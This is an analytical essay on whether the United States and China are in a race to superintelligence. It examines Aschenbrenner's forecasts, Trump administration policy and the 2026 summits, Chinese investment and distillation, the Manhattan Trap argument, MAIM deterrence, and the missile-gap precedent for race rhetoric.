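Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little, but that cheating would be irresistible if a few months' head start on superintelligence decided everything. He therefore wanted the democracies to build a lead of about two years, spend some of that time on safety, and offer China a deal once it was clear that China would lose. China would give up its own project in return for a share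 of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that promise, because by then nobody could make the United States keep it.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and Congress spending trillions. One of his headings is "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He insists that he is describing this outcome, not recommending it, but he then recommends starting the project early.

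The government Aschenbrenner predicts would control the researchers, the chips and the secrets, so it could also stop the work, and no American company could carry on in its place. The "someone else will" argument would then depend entirely on what foreign governments would do.

His political forecast has been less accurate than his technical one. By December 2026 the laboratories had not merged, and the White House had asked them to police themselves. His forecast runs to 2028, and he did expect Washington to act late. Still, this gap in accuracy is what one would expect if a trend in computing is more useful for predicting what machines will do than what governments will do.

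### The American position

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but not the proposed programme. Its main policy document on AI, published in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes winning as both a national security and an economic imperative.

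The plan describes a different race from Aschenbrenner's. Its three parts cover faster innovation, data centres and power stations, and diplomacy and security, and its aim is for other countries to buy American chips and models so that American standards prevail. A contest for customers has no end point. A country that comes second by six months loses some sales, and both sides can follow the same safety rules while they compete, as rival aircraft makers do. The claim that any delay would be fatal makes sense only if there is one decisive machine, and the plan's main proposals do not depend on that.

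By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slower pace, but Trump refused. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared fears about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax, and said critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

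A large lead over China is a poor reason for the United States to refuse to slow down, because the further behind China is, the less the United States risks by taking extra time. Aschenbrenner wanted his country to have a lead so that it could use some of it to slow down. Trump's reasoning works if the aim is to stay as far ahead as possible, but then no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down.

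Three days later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In December the White House said that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These steps could make the companies more careful, but they don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

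On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This makes proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid superintelligence but leave ordinary AI alone, harder to explain, because the official term for both is the same.

The administration has nevertheless talked to China. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, and Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did agree on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo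 Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), though Trump said they had not discussed what superintelligence means. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of this restricts the training of larger models, and an army could claim to keep the military promise without letting anyone check. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the two governments are too hostile to agree on anything about AI.

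### How far China has been racing

In 2024, Aschenbrenner urged America to win the race to AGI. He also wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that he thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet entered that race.

In *The most dangerous fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, found little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first. Beijing's policy concentrated on putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and public services. The plan that China's cabinet published that August fits his reading, since its main targets are for adoption, including more than 70 per cent for agents and smart devices by 2027.

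Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Yet Chinese companies have spent far less than their American rivals. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, and it later said it would exceed that amount. Alphabet planned to spend more than three times the $53 billion in 2026 alone.

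The race view has better support on results. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Chinese laboratories still produce the strongest models that anyone can download. An American company that stopped alone would not stay ahead for long. But Aschenbrenner thought the democracies would need a lead of two years to handle superintelligence safely, so the small gap also makes his way of winning the race look unlikely.

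Neither American nor Chinese chip policy looks like part of an all-out race. The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but in December 2025 Trump said NVIDIA could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales say they keep China dependent on American technology, which makes sense in a contest for customers. But a government that believed a few months' lead would decide who rules the world would be very unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying some of the NVIDIA chips they were allowed to have, because it wanted them to use Chinese ones. This slows Chinese AI now, though it may help China in the long run.

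BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. So the race view describes American policy better at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier.

### When the leader carries the follower

How Chinese laboratories stay so close matters as much as the size of the gap. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

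Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, the complaint weakens the case for racing. A follower that learns from the leader moves faster when the leader does, and slows down when the leader stops. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let the follower's speed be

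speed = a + k × gap

where a is the progress it makes by itself each year, the gap is how far behind it is, and k is how quickly it closes that gap by copying. If the leader moves at a steady speed g, the follower settles into the same speed, and its delay in years is

delay = (1 − a/g) ÷ k

If g is 10 units a year, a is 4 and k is 1, the follower stays 0.6 years behind, or about seven months. The table compares the follower with a rival that is also seven months behind but makes 10 units of progress a year without copying. The numbers are invented, apart from the seven months.

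| What the leader does | Rival that learns from the leader | Independent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stops: time until the rival catches up | 11 months | 7 months |
| Stops: advance of the best model after three years, instead of 30 units | 8 units | 24 units |
| Doubles its speed: lead after three years | 9 months | 22 months |

The race argument is strong against an independent rival, because stopping gains little time and speeding up builds a long lead. If the rival copies, however, stopping removes almost three-quarters of the next three years' progress, while doubling the pace adds only about two months to the lead and eventually nearly doubles the rival's pace too.

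In this model, the leader cannot extend its lead beyond 1/k, here one year, by moving faster, so a two-year lead requires making copying harder. Halving k would double the lead to about 14 months, whereas halving the follower's own progress, which is roughly what chip controls attempt, would lengthen it only to about ten months. This supports Aschenbrenner's demand for much better security and gives anyone worried about China a reason to prefer secrecy to speed.

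Aschenbrenner's case for taking China seriously relies largely on China stealing American research. Theft, like distillation, would yield nothing new if American laboratories produced nothing new. But the real values of a and k are unknown, and a follower that could no longer copy might put more effort into its own research. Chinese laboratories have published original methods that American ones now use, so a is clearly not zero.

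### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if Aschenbrenner is right about the military stakes, the case for racing fails. They derive three dangers from two assumptions that supporters of racing make: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive.

A race between states to build all-powerful AI carries three risks. The first is war, because a state that expects its rival to become all-powerful within months has a strong reason to attack before that happens, even if the attack would do it great harm. The second is loss of control over the AI, since a race leaves little time to make it safe. The third is that a race meant to protect liberal democracy could end it, even if the democratic side wins and its AI obeys. Whoever commands a system that can overpower every other country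 can also use it to overpower their own courts, legislature and voters.

Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first and notes that some analysts thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, about when he expected human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. He answers the third danger by putting the government in charge, arguing that constitutions and courts have a longer record than company boards. That record, however, comes from governments that needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and he expects robots to replace both.

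Katzke and Futerman's argument is effective because supporters of a race cannot reject its premises without losing their reason to race. If superintelligence would bring only a moderate advantage, for example, a rival has less reason to attack, but a state could also survive coming second. Their conclusion that cooperation is achievable is weaker, because it requires both governments to think the danger is serious, and Trump calls the danger a hoax.

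### Deterrence instead of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose that fear of attack may soon stop states from pursuing superintelligence where trust cannot. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks on its data centres and going as far as bombing if those failed. No country would try, because each would expect this response.

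*Superintelligence Strategy* says it is describing a situation that may arise anyway, as strategists once described mutual assured destruction, and not calling for attacks. It contrasts this situation with plans to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence.

If they are right, a third outcome is possible, in which no country gets superintelligence for some time. Governments would restrain each other without a treaty or mutual trust, purely out of the same self-interest that is supposed to make a race unavoidable.

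It is doubtful how long deterrence could hold AI back. *Against racing to AGI* considers it promising but expects it to slow AI, not halt it permanently. If countries protected their data centres well enough against hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous. There is also no obvious point at which a rival should attack. Everybody can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival would have to judge from outside which training run went too far. Attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary product, and waiting too long could make the threat useless.

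Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is building, as does a treaty. Inspectors who enter a data centre by agreement will learn more than spies who watch it from outside. However, Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AI badly, and discusses alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

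### How declaring a race can start one

Well before these proposals, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the danger of a race from the danger of talking about one. A race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes other countries feel threatened and makes caution at home look like surrender.

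American politicians did something similar in the late 1950s, when they warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of such missiles ready and that the United States was ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built enough to overtake it. The Soviet retreat over Cuba in 1962 had also convinced Moscow that it needed more missiles, so the false alarm was not the only cause. But each side's build-up gave the other a real reason to continue.

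With AI, the first effect is to change what each government expects the other to do, which can shift the two-player game described earlier from restraint to a race. An official plan called *Winning the Race* lowers China's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. A secret American project backed by trillions of dollars would lower it much further, and would be the surest way to make the Chinese Communist Party take AI competition seriously.

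The second effect is on domestic regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces how technology companies promoted the race story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Wang championed the race for years and wrote a public letter to Trump about it in January 2025, weeks before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. The companies' interest in the story is a reason to seek evidence about China from people who do not sell AI, though the story may still be true and some of those who tell it plainly believe it.

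In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School published essays by diplomats, economists and security experts who think that describing AI development as a race hides the political and economic choices that shape it. Nobody has shown how much talk of a race has changed Chinese policy, and Chinese leaders had their own reasons to want strong AI and domestically made chips. In a 2017 plan that came before most of this rhetoric, China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

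Xi's appeals for cooperation are not conclusive either. A country that is behind gains if the country in front slows down, so he might make these appeals whether or not he worried about safety. An American offer to accept inspectors at the largest data centres in both countries would be a better test, because an insincere government would have to refuse it or admit foreign inspectors. Trump's stated position is that the country in front should not open up to the other, which rules out such an offer.
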